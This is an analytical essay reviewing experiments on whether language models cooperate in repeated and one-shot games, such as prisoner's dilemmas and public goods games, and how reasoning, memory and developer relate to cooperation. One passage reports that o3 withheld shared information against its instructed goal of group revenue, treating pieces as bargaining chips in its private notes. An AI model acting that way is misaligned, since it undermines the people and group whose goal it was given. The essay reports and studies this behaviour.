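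Changing the game is a better test of why a model chose as it did than reading its explanation. In a preliminary trial, Li and Shirado gave o1 a larger endowment in the public goods game, and it cooperated somewhat more. A larger endowment doesn't change which option has the higher payoff, so a model that only compared payoffs would have made the same choice. Researchers could also edit the payoff comparison in a model's reasoning and check whether its choice changes.

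Kundu and colleagues told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Concern for the model's own payoff was common in the reasoning at every level, and concern for joint welfare was mostly absent.

Many of these models treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. The payoffs in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the partner matches the model's choice with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation looks better when b is above one half.

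Philosophers have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. Proponents of *evidential decision theory* treat a player's own choice as evidence about what a similar partner will do. Proponents of *causal decision theory* object that cooperating doesn't make the partner cooperate, so defecting earns one more point whatever the partner does. In classical game theory, as in the causal view, defection is the dominant strategy.

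Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores based on random die rolls, which contain no information about a partner. Still, higher reasoning effort brought models' choices closer to Kundu and colleagues' formal version of the similarity calculation. More reasoning about its own payoff can therefore lead a model to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma if it predicts that its partner will reason the same way.

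## When refusing to cooperate is not the best response

Defection is the dominant strategy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but in a repeated game a player may lose more by defecting than they gain, because their partner can retaliate in later rounds. Several studies report that reasoning models also cooperate less in repeated games. Whether this is more rational depends on how the other players would have responded to cooperation.

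### How a possible next round changes the answer

Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a partner who plays *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for good. Let δ be the chance that each round is followed by another. A player who always cooperates expects a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

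5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. (The same formula applies if the game never ends but the player gives each round only δ times the weight of the one before.)

| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 75% | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 30.0 | 14.0 |

If both players use grim trigger and δ is at least 0.5, neither can gain by switching strategies, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. The threshold is higher against *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player can defect once, gaining 2 points, then cooperate again and lose only 3 points in the next round. Steady cooperation is therefore the best response only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.

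Cooperating with a partner who always defects never improves a player's payoff, so permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however likely another round is. A model's cooperation rate in a repeated game is therefore not proof of good or bad reasoning.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when players know the number of rounds, but that cooperation becomes feasible when they can't foresee the end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to reinterpret their results for this reason. The first version of their paper described a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known maximum length, in which theory predicts constant defection. But the models were never told the maximum, so their cooperation rate of 89 to 95% can be equilibrium play if they expected the game to continue.

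Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested models on both sides of the threshold. They entered the models in tournaments against ten programmed strategies, including grim trigger and tit-for-tat, and told the models that each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. At 75%, δ is only 0.25, so even grim trigger gives a player no reason to cooperate. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions and exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly in hostile populations, where the Gemini models were closer to best response. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the difference to strategic style, but the newer Gemini model, 2.5 Flash, could reason before answering and its OpenAI counterpart, GPT-4o mini, could not. They also ran each tournament only once.

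People respond to the chance of another round as well, though not as sharply as the formula implies. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated a human experiment with six language models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so the grim-trigger threshold was 35/65, or about 0.54. People cooperated 9% of the time when δ was 0, 27% when it was 0.5 and 38% when it was 0.75. The models also cooperated more when another round was possible, but Zheng and colleagues found their play more rigid than people's.

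### Earning more than the partner

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four, with 100 runs for each possible mix of the two models. The models didn't know in advance that the game would repeat. After each round, they received another 100 points and learned how many others had contributed.

Cooperation is easier to sustain in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma above. If the other three players use grim trigger, contributing earns 200 points a round, while keeping the points earns 250 once and 100 from then on. Contributing is the best response if δ is at least one third.

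Groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. These totals appear to be each group's combined gain beyond its endowments, which can be at most 4,000 (100 points for each of four players in each of ten rounds). If so, the o1 groups achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but the rules guarantee this whether or not o1 played a best response. All four players get the same share of the pool, so anyone who keeps 100 points finishes the round exactly 100 ahead of anyone who contributes. Whether keeping the points was o1's best response depends on what it would have earned by contributing. Each contribution reduces the giver's earnings by 50 points, and each extra contribution from someone else increases them by 50. A contribution therefore increases the giver's total earnings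 if it leads the others to make more than one additional contribution in later rounds.

The models responded to each other. GPT-4o contributed less over time when o1 was in the group, and the decline was steeper with more copies of o1. o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. Li and Shirado didn't measure how many later contributions each contribution led to, so we can't tell whether o1 lost points by free-riding.

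The low earnings of the all-o1 groups don't settle this either. If the other three players would keep their points regardless, the fourth player's best response is to keep its own. Each of the four copies may have been playing a best response to the others while the group remained in a bad equilibrium.

### Rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined one of two institutions and contributed up to 20 tokens to that institution's pool. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the institution's members. Only one of the institutions then let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away.

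| Model | Average gift (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |

People in the original experiment gave 18.3 tokens on average. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, but most of their comparisons are between models that differ in more than reasoning. The three o3-mini rows, however, come from one trained model, which gave more tokens as its reasoning effort increased. Li and Shirado found the opposite when they switched thinking on in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The o3-mini result is weak evidence, though, because the high-effort row is a single run.

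Although o3-mini gave more at higher effort, it earned less, and the rules of the game show why. With no gifts and no punishment, each agent gets 40 tokens a round. Every token given adds 0.6 to the group's total. A reward only moves a token from one member to another, but a token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. So

average payoff = 40 + 0.6 × average gift − 4 × average number of punishment tokens

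GPT-4o never punished, and the formula gives it a payoff of 48.2, close to the reported 48.1. For o3-mini at high effort, gifts alone would bring the payoff to 47.5, 10.6 more than it got. Its copies must have spent about 2.6 tokens each per round on punishment, compared with about 0.5 at low effort. The high-effort copies would have earned more if none had ever given or punished. The same is barely true of o1-mini, which averaged slightly below 40.

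Whether free-riding is the best response depends on the institution. Without sanctions, each token given returns 1.6/n tokens to the giver in an institution with n members. That is 0.8 with two members and 0.23 with seven, so the dominant strategy in a single round is to give nothing. But a lone member gets back 1.6 tokens for each one given and should give all 20. o1-mini chose the sanctioning institution only 28% of the time, or about two agents in seven, so some copies may well have been alone there. The averages don't separate these cases, in which giving more benefits only the giver.

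Sanctions can also make contributing the best response in a large institution. With seven members, a member who keeps all 20 tokens gains 15.4 compared with contributing them, but loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing the free-rider. Rewards for contributors can have the same effect, and all the models rewarded more than they punished. Llama 3.3 noted in one explanation that a large contribution might influence other members' rewards and punishments. In another, o1-mini argued that contributing nothing maximised its payoff because its institution had no way to enforce cooperation. That is correct for a single round, but o1-mini had also chosen that institution.

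### Withholding help that costs nothing

Models that withhold help only to protect their own payoff should help when doing so doesn't lower it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut had ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information. The pieces were spread among the copies, and a public directory showed who held what. Copies could request and send pieces without penalty, and the sender kept any piece it sent. The prompt told every copy to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

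The best policy is simple. Each agent asks for everything it lacks, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it can. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17% of that), while the less capable o3-mini completed 103 (50%). Across eight models, scores on a general chatbot leaderboard didn't predict the result.

A low score could mean that a model wouldn't send information or that it was bad at requesting information and submitting tasks. To separate these explanations, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece of information, so the models only had to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the models only had to ask and submit. The table shows the number of completed tasks as a share of the optimum.

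| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash sent information readily but was poor at getting it. The three OpenAI models in the table had the opposite problem. They ran the process almost perfectly when answers arrived automatically, but did badly when the group's success depended on them answering.

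o3-mini's results, however, don't clearly prove that it was unwilling to share. It answered 95% of requests in normal play but did far worse when software made the requests. If it had simply been unwilling, it should have scored low in both conditions. The automated requests may have overwhelmed it or changed how it interpreted the situation.

The evidence is stronger for o3. When the researchers paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information, a tenth of the value of a task, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half the optimum. A model that was merely unable to answer requests wouldn't improve so much for a small bonus. In its private notes, o3 also treated information as something to trade and called one piece a "great bargaining chip". But spelling out the three-step policy also raised its output, by 83%, so part of the problem may have been that it didn't see what the goal required.

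Withholding a useful piece is never a best response for an agent whose goal is group revenue. It could benefit a selfish agent only as a bargaining tactic, and ten copies using that tactic completed about three tasks each instead of 20. Low cooperation here therefore did not bring models closer to best response under either goal. It was also not typical of reasoning models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, came closest to the optimum. The three models that shared least came from one company, as we would expect under the developer view.

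### Generous and extortionate partners

Newer reasoning models cooperate readily when their partner does. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Three older models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o, distinguished less between the two kinds of partner and cooperated with generous ones in about 74% of rounds.

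Both scripts tie the two players' long-run scores together. The generous script rewards cooperation and often forgives defection. It keeps its own score at or below the other player's, and the two players can't both average more than 5, so steady cooperation is the best long-run response. The reasoning models came close to steady cooperation, although they differed in the final round.

An extortionate partner cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile and takes most of the benefit. Suppose, for these payoffs, that such a partner follows three rules:

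- After mutual cooperation, it cooperates 7 times in 9.
- After defecting against a cooperator, it cooperates 2 times in 3.
- After the other player defects, it always defects.

Over a long game, the best response to the extortioner is to keep cooperating, even though the extortioner earns more. The extortioner cooperates in three quarters of rounds against a player who always cooperates, so that player averages 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25 points a round, while the extortioner averages 5.5. A player who always defects soon gets only 3 points a round. Tit-for-tat eventually does no better, because once both players defect in the same round, neither ever cooperates again.

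De Melo and colleagues found that tit-for-tat usually best described how the reasoning models played against extortioners. If their script worked like this example, the models lost points by refusing to cooperate. People also refused to cooperate fully with extortioners in an experiment reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014). The extortioners outscored every human opponent, but these refusals reduced the extortioners' earnings even more than the people's own, so extortion paid less than generosity.

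Refusing may still be sensible if the partner might give in. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people who knew they were playing a computer and played for long enough learned to cooperate about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. De Melo and colleagues told the models that their partner came from an online pool of participants. Repeating the test with partners described as fixed programs would show whether the models were trying to change the partner's behaviour or had missed the better response.

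Models don't always find the best response to a fixed program, even when fairness isn't involved. Zheng and colleagues had models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that repeated its move whenever it lost. Once a player wins a round, repeating the same move wins every later round. People beat this program comfortably, but five of the six models lost to it on points. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost by the widest margin. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also used reasoning, won.

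De Melo and colleagues also ran a game in which cooperation was the dominant strategy. Cooperating yielded 8 against a cooperator and 7 against a defector, while defecting yielded 7 and 3. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time because they often copied their partner's defections. The reasoning models always cooperated, and almost always did so even at minimal thinking effort, which suggests that the improvement came at least partly from training. However, the researchers acknowledge that the newer models also differ in scale, data and tuning.

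### Long memories

A player needs some memory to reward cooperation or punish defection. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds models could see in four repeated social dilemmas. Each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, up to a limit of 500, and the prompt told models to maximise their long-term reward.

When neither copy of a model could see any past rounds, neither could retaliate against defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 3 12B then cooperated only 2.7% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 42%. As best response predicts, cooperation rose when the copies could see one past round, reaching 100% for both models.

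But cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. When the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% to 21%. The models' rewards also fell. In a trust game, Gemma's cooperation dropped from 51% to 9.5%, and its reward from 8.6 to 5.2.

The content of the history affected cooperation, not just its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, all five models they tested cooperated much more. Retaliation makes cooperation an equilibrium, so reacting to a partner's defections isn't a mistake in itself, but a player who never tries to cooperate again can lose many points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating once with a defector loses one point. If that restores mutual cooperation, it gains 2 points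 in each later round, or 198 on average when δ is 0.99, so trying is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of success.

Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time in one game when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. In the other three games, it still cooperated every time after reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives models more room to list past defections, which then seem to justify retaliation.

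The kind of reasoning a model is trained on seems to affect how much it cooperates. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples from the public goods game that emphasised long-term consequences. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma, which wasn't in the training data. The researchers selected the examples by their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate rather than to consider long-term consequences. Pairing it with a partner who always defects would help to distinguish the two, because a model that reasoned well about the future would stop cooperating.

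### One word before playing

Sometimes models refuse to cooperate because they expect others to refuse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models, none with reasoning training, play a stag hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If any hunt a hare, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting the stag is a best response only if the chance that all three others will do so is at least 30%. If the others choose independently and are equally likely to hunt the stag, each must be at least 67% likely to do so.

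The models never hunted the stag when they couldn't communicate. When each could first send the others a single word, they hunted it 96.7% of the time. The messages weren't binding and didn't change the payoffs, so they must have worked by changing what the models expected of each other. Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern for GPT-4o and for o1-preview, which was one of the reasoning models that cooperated poorly in the game with institutions. So o1-preview's refusal to hunt the stag didn't reflect a fixed preference for the safe option.

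This is easier than restoring cooperation in a social dilemma, because nobody gains by abandoning the stag once everyone else has chosen it. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game in which four players could pay to punish each other. When the experimenters multiplied the pool by four, players got back one token for each one they contributed, so contributing cost them nothing. Messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and average payoffs from 458 to 480 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou call this outcome optimal, but under the stated rules, full contributions without punishment should have earned each player 800 tokens.

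With the usual multiplier of 1.6, contributing again lowered a player's own payoff. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Higher contributions should have increased payoffs, so the loss must have come from punishment. Each player would have earned 200 tokens if nobody had contributed or punished.

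## Cooperation across model sizes, generations and developers

Larger and newer models don't consistently cooperate less than smaller and older ones, as we would expect if capability itself made models less cooperative. Some cooperate less and others more, and the direction can reverse from one release to the next. Affonso has the largest set of comparisons, with 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The view that cooperation depends on the developer rests mainly on this study. The differences in cooperation are large, but they support weaker conclusions about developers than Affonso draws, because the models didn't all face the same opponents.

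### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds and the full history. Ten games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Average cooperation in these ten ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, and strategic depth scores from 0.54 to 0.90. The standard deviation was 6% of the average for coordination, 11% for strategic depth and about 52% for cooperation.

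Similar scores don't prove that the models play almost rationally. Differences in skill may not show up in simple games but appear in harder ones, as they did in Shadarevian and colleagues' card games. Affonso also gives the wrong solution for at least one of the five depth games. In that game, two players each ask for $11 to $20. The player who asks for less receives that amount, and if the requests are equal, the players split it. Affonso gives $15 as the equilibrium, but the best reply to $15 is $14, which earns $14 instead of $7.50. The undercutting continues until both players ask for $11.

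A bigger problem with comparing cooperation rates is that the two groups of models faced different opponents. The sixteen mostly small models played one another, copies of themselves and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, five times per pairing. The nine frontier models played only the programs, once each. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do, so the table also shows how each model responded to its opponent's last move.

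| Model | Opponents | Average cooperation | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Models and programs | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Models and programs | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Models and programs | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Models and programs | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and programs | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
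| GPT-4.1 | Programs | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.3 | Programs | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programs | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Models and programs | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Models and programs | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and programs | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programs | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programs | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
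| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and programs | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Programs | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programs | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |

OpenAI's decline is clear among its small models. Affonso describes a steady fall from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, a sequence that mixes two sizes, but cooperation also falls within each size. The Mini models went from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%, and the Nano models from 15.1% to 1.5%. (Affonso says that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By these figures, cooperation falls to an eighth of its old level and defection nearly doubles.)

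OpenAI's full-size models show no such decline. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7% of decisions, GPT-5.3 in 23.0% and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%. The margins of error for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 overlap. Affonso interprets GPT-5.4's partial recovery as a sign that larger models within a generation cooperate more, which fits GPT-5.4's large lead over GPT-5 Mini and Nano. But size can't easily explain why GPT-5.4 cooperated more than twice as often as GPT-5.3.

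Cooperation rose with each generation of Google's Flash models, which all faced the same kinds of opponents. The rise came entirely from reciprocity. After an opponent cooperated, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but after a defection it almost never did. This strategy is close to grim trigger, and against opponents who reward cooperation it is closer to best response than constant defection is. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro fell back to 35.7%, well below Gemini 3 Pro.

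Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models cooperated far more than its cheaper Haiku model, but much of the gap may come from their opponents' behavior. After the first round, Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. If Opus had kept its own responses but faced Haiku's mix of opponent moves, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time, compared with Haiku's 37%, and the gap would have shrunk from 32 points to 12. This adjustment is rough because Opus's own cooperation led to some of its opponents' cooperation. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated at nearly the same rate, so there is no sign that cooperation increases further from Sonnet to Opus.

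### How much the developer explains

The developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation, as calculated from Affonso's 25 average rates. Assigning the models to developers at random would account for 25% on average, partly because three developers have only one model each, and a single model always matches its own average. Whether a model played other models or only programs accounts for 36%, compared with 4% expected by chance, but this figure combines the effects of model size and type of opponent.

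The best evidence for a developer effect comes from the nine frontier models, which faced the same programs. Anthropic's four models cooperated 69.0 to 71.5% of the time, while the five from OpenAI and Google cooperated 23.0 to 56.2% of the time. But among the small models, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 cooperated less than OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

Affonso's data also can't show that reasoning matters less than the developer. The study lists GPT-5 Mini as a model without thinking, but *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a reasoning model. Part of the decline in cooperation in OpenAI's small models could therefore come from reasoning. Where Affonso compared thinking and standard versions directly, the effect was small. Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with thinking and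 39.8% without, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). But R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's two-option dilemmas, which gave models no history of play.

### The last round

In a game of known length, the last round helps distinguish strategic cooperation from cooperation for other reasons. In the ten-round example used earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 14 by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting.

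No plan scores more than 32 points. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points immediately, but in any round before the last, it also makes tit-for-tat defect in the next round. The player then loses 4 points if that next round is the last and 3 if it isn't. Defection therefore raises the total score only in round ten, when the opponent can't respond.

Affonso's programs included all five opponents in this table, which shows how much the best plan depends on the opponent.

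| Opponent | Always defect | Always cooperate | Cooperate, then defect in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 14 | 30 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | 14 | 30 | 32 |
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 | 32 |
| Always defects | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 30 | 15 | 16.5 |

If both players reason by backward induction, they defect in every round and earn 10 points each. Each expects the other to defect in round ten whatever happens, so cooperating in round nine can't earn a reward, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. A model that defects from the start is following this equilibrium, but against tit-for-tat it scores 18 points less than it could.

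Affonso found three patterns among the models, which these examples illustrate.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 cooperated as much in the last round as in the round before. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round, when it always defected, while GPT-5 Nano defected from the start. Models from the same company did not always play alike. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played much more like Gemini 3 Pro than like GPT-5 Nano, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 fell between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

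Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the best response to tit-for-tat and grim trigger, though not to a program that always cooperates. It can also be an equilibrium between rational players who are unsure about each other. Affonso cites a 1982 result by Kreps and colleagues, in which players cooperate for most of a finite game to maintain a reputation. GPT-5 Nano's pattern is the best response to three of the five programs in the table, but it scores far below the best response against the other two.

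Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation is never a best response in a prisoner's dilemma. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not apply backward induction. Concern for the opponent's points doesn't explain the behavior well on its own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who gives those points enough weight to cooperate with a cooperator in the last round would also cooperate with a defector, but Opus defected in 43% of last rounds. The results fit better with Opus copying its opponent's previous move through the last round. Against tit-for-tat, doing so in the last round loses only 2 points.

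### The same partners for every developer

De Melo and colleagues had all their models face the same scripted partners, which removes the main problem in Affonso's comparison. Over 20 rounds, the differences between developers nearly disappeared among the newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4% and Gemini 3 52.3%. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o 42.9%. OpenAI's model therefore became more cooperative between generations, while Anthropic's barely changed.

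The models still differed in the last round against generous partners. Claude always cooperated, as Affonso's results would suggest, and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the prompt gave the partner a cooperative reputation. If the reputation was competitive, Gemini cooperated more when the partner's face had shown cooperative emotions. The Gemini 3 models never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, which had no reputations or faces. Their last-round defection therefore depends on the setting.

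Other experiments also give different rankings of developers. Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models the most cooperative. The developer made almost no difference in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma of Kundu and colleagues, where all the current models defected. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Qwen cooperated in every round, while Microsoft's Phi cooperated in 28% of rounds with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners. Unlike Phi, people cooperated less with changing partners (28.5%) than with a fixed one (56.1%). Cooperation earns less when partners change, because the one who benefits may not be there to return the favour, so Qwen's steady cooperation doesn't look strategic.

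### Strategies that compete in simulated populations

Several studies prompt language models to write complete strategies, then simulate which ones spread. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used this method, developed by Willis and colleagues, to compare newer models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into code. The simulation starts with 12 agents, four of each type. At each step, one agent is copied and the copy replaces another agent. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. The simulation ends when only one type remains.

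If payoffs made no difference, each type of agent would take over in a third of runs. With a direct prompt, aggressive agents took over in 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took over in 4% of runs for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14% for GPT-4o. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the cooperative bias of earlier models has persisted and that a model's developer predicts the outcome better than its generation does. But the two Google models differed by as much as any pair, and each model had converted its own strategies into code, so coding ability could have affected the results.

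*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removes the coding problem for four Chinese developers by using GPT-5.4 Mini to convert all the strategies. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over under each of three kinds of prompt. The last column shows what the aggressive strategies earned with the direct prompt, as a share of what the cooperative ones earned.

| Model | Direct prompt | Real-world story | Strategy revised by the model | Relative earnings of aggressive strategies |
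|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 14% | 12% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 13% | 61% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 21% | 23% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 16% | 73% |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes from the direct prompt that the developer determines how cooperative a model tends to be, but changing the prompt made more difference. Qwen3-Max went from 1% to 14% when the prompt presented the dilemma as a real-world story, and Kimi went from well below DeepSeek to above it. The study also tests only one model per developer and one set of strategies per model and prompt, so the differences may not hold for the developers' other models.

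The prompt told each model which attitude to adopt, so a low takeover rate doesn't mean that a model prefers to cooperate. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, so its cooperative strategies retaliated and both sides earned about 1 point a round, while cooperative strategies earned 3 against each other. The aggressive strategies rarely took over because they were bad at exploiting others. With the direct prompt, ranking the models by takeover rate gives the same order as ranking them by their aggressive strategies' relative earnings. A model that wrote more effective aggressive strategies would therefore look more dangerous on this measure, even if it cooperated more when left to choose.

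To check the converter's influence, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 convert about a tenth of the strategies again. The rate of aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 percentage points, but this was a weak test because the other nine tenths of the strategies stayed the same. The most common winner changed in five of 12 cases, always between cooperative and neutral. These two types often earn the same 3 points a round from each other, so chance largely decides which takes over.

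Willis and colleagues, however, found that in games with larger groups, newer models told to write exploitative strategies tended to produce worse results for the group than older ones. In a public goods game, groups made up only of Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies earned the lowest possible payoff. This partly reflects that the model followed the prompt, since its collective and exploitative strategies were very different, while those of the small, older Mistral 7B were nearly the same. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well in this game even when it had been told to make every strategy exploitative.

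In a later version of the study, simulated users copied whichever model and attitude had earned more. Groups of four achieved 65% of the possible gain from cooperation in the public goods game, but groups of 64 achieved only 4%. The rules explain much of this difference, because a contributor gets back half of each contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Retaliation also works less well, because withholding a contribution punishes the whole group, whereas tit-for-tat punishes only the defector. Zúñiga Bolívar's games had only two players at a time, which may be why cooperation survived there.

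Selection can also favour cooperation when the rules support it. Tewolde and colleagues found that selection raised cooperative outcomes to 90–100% in games with added mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Kimi K2 agents wrote programs that competed under simulated evolution. Cooperative agents did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, possibly because tit-for-tat is easy to program.

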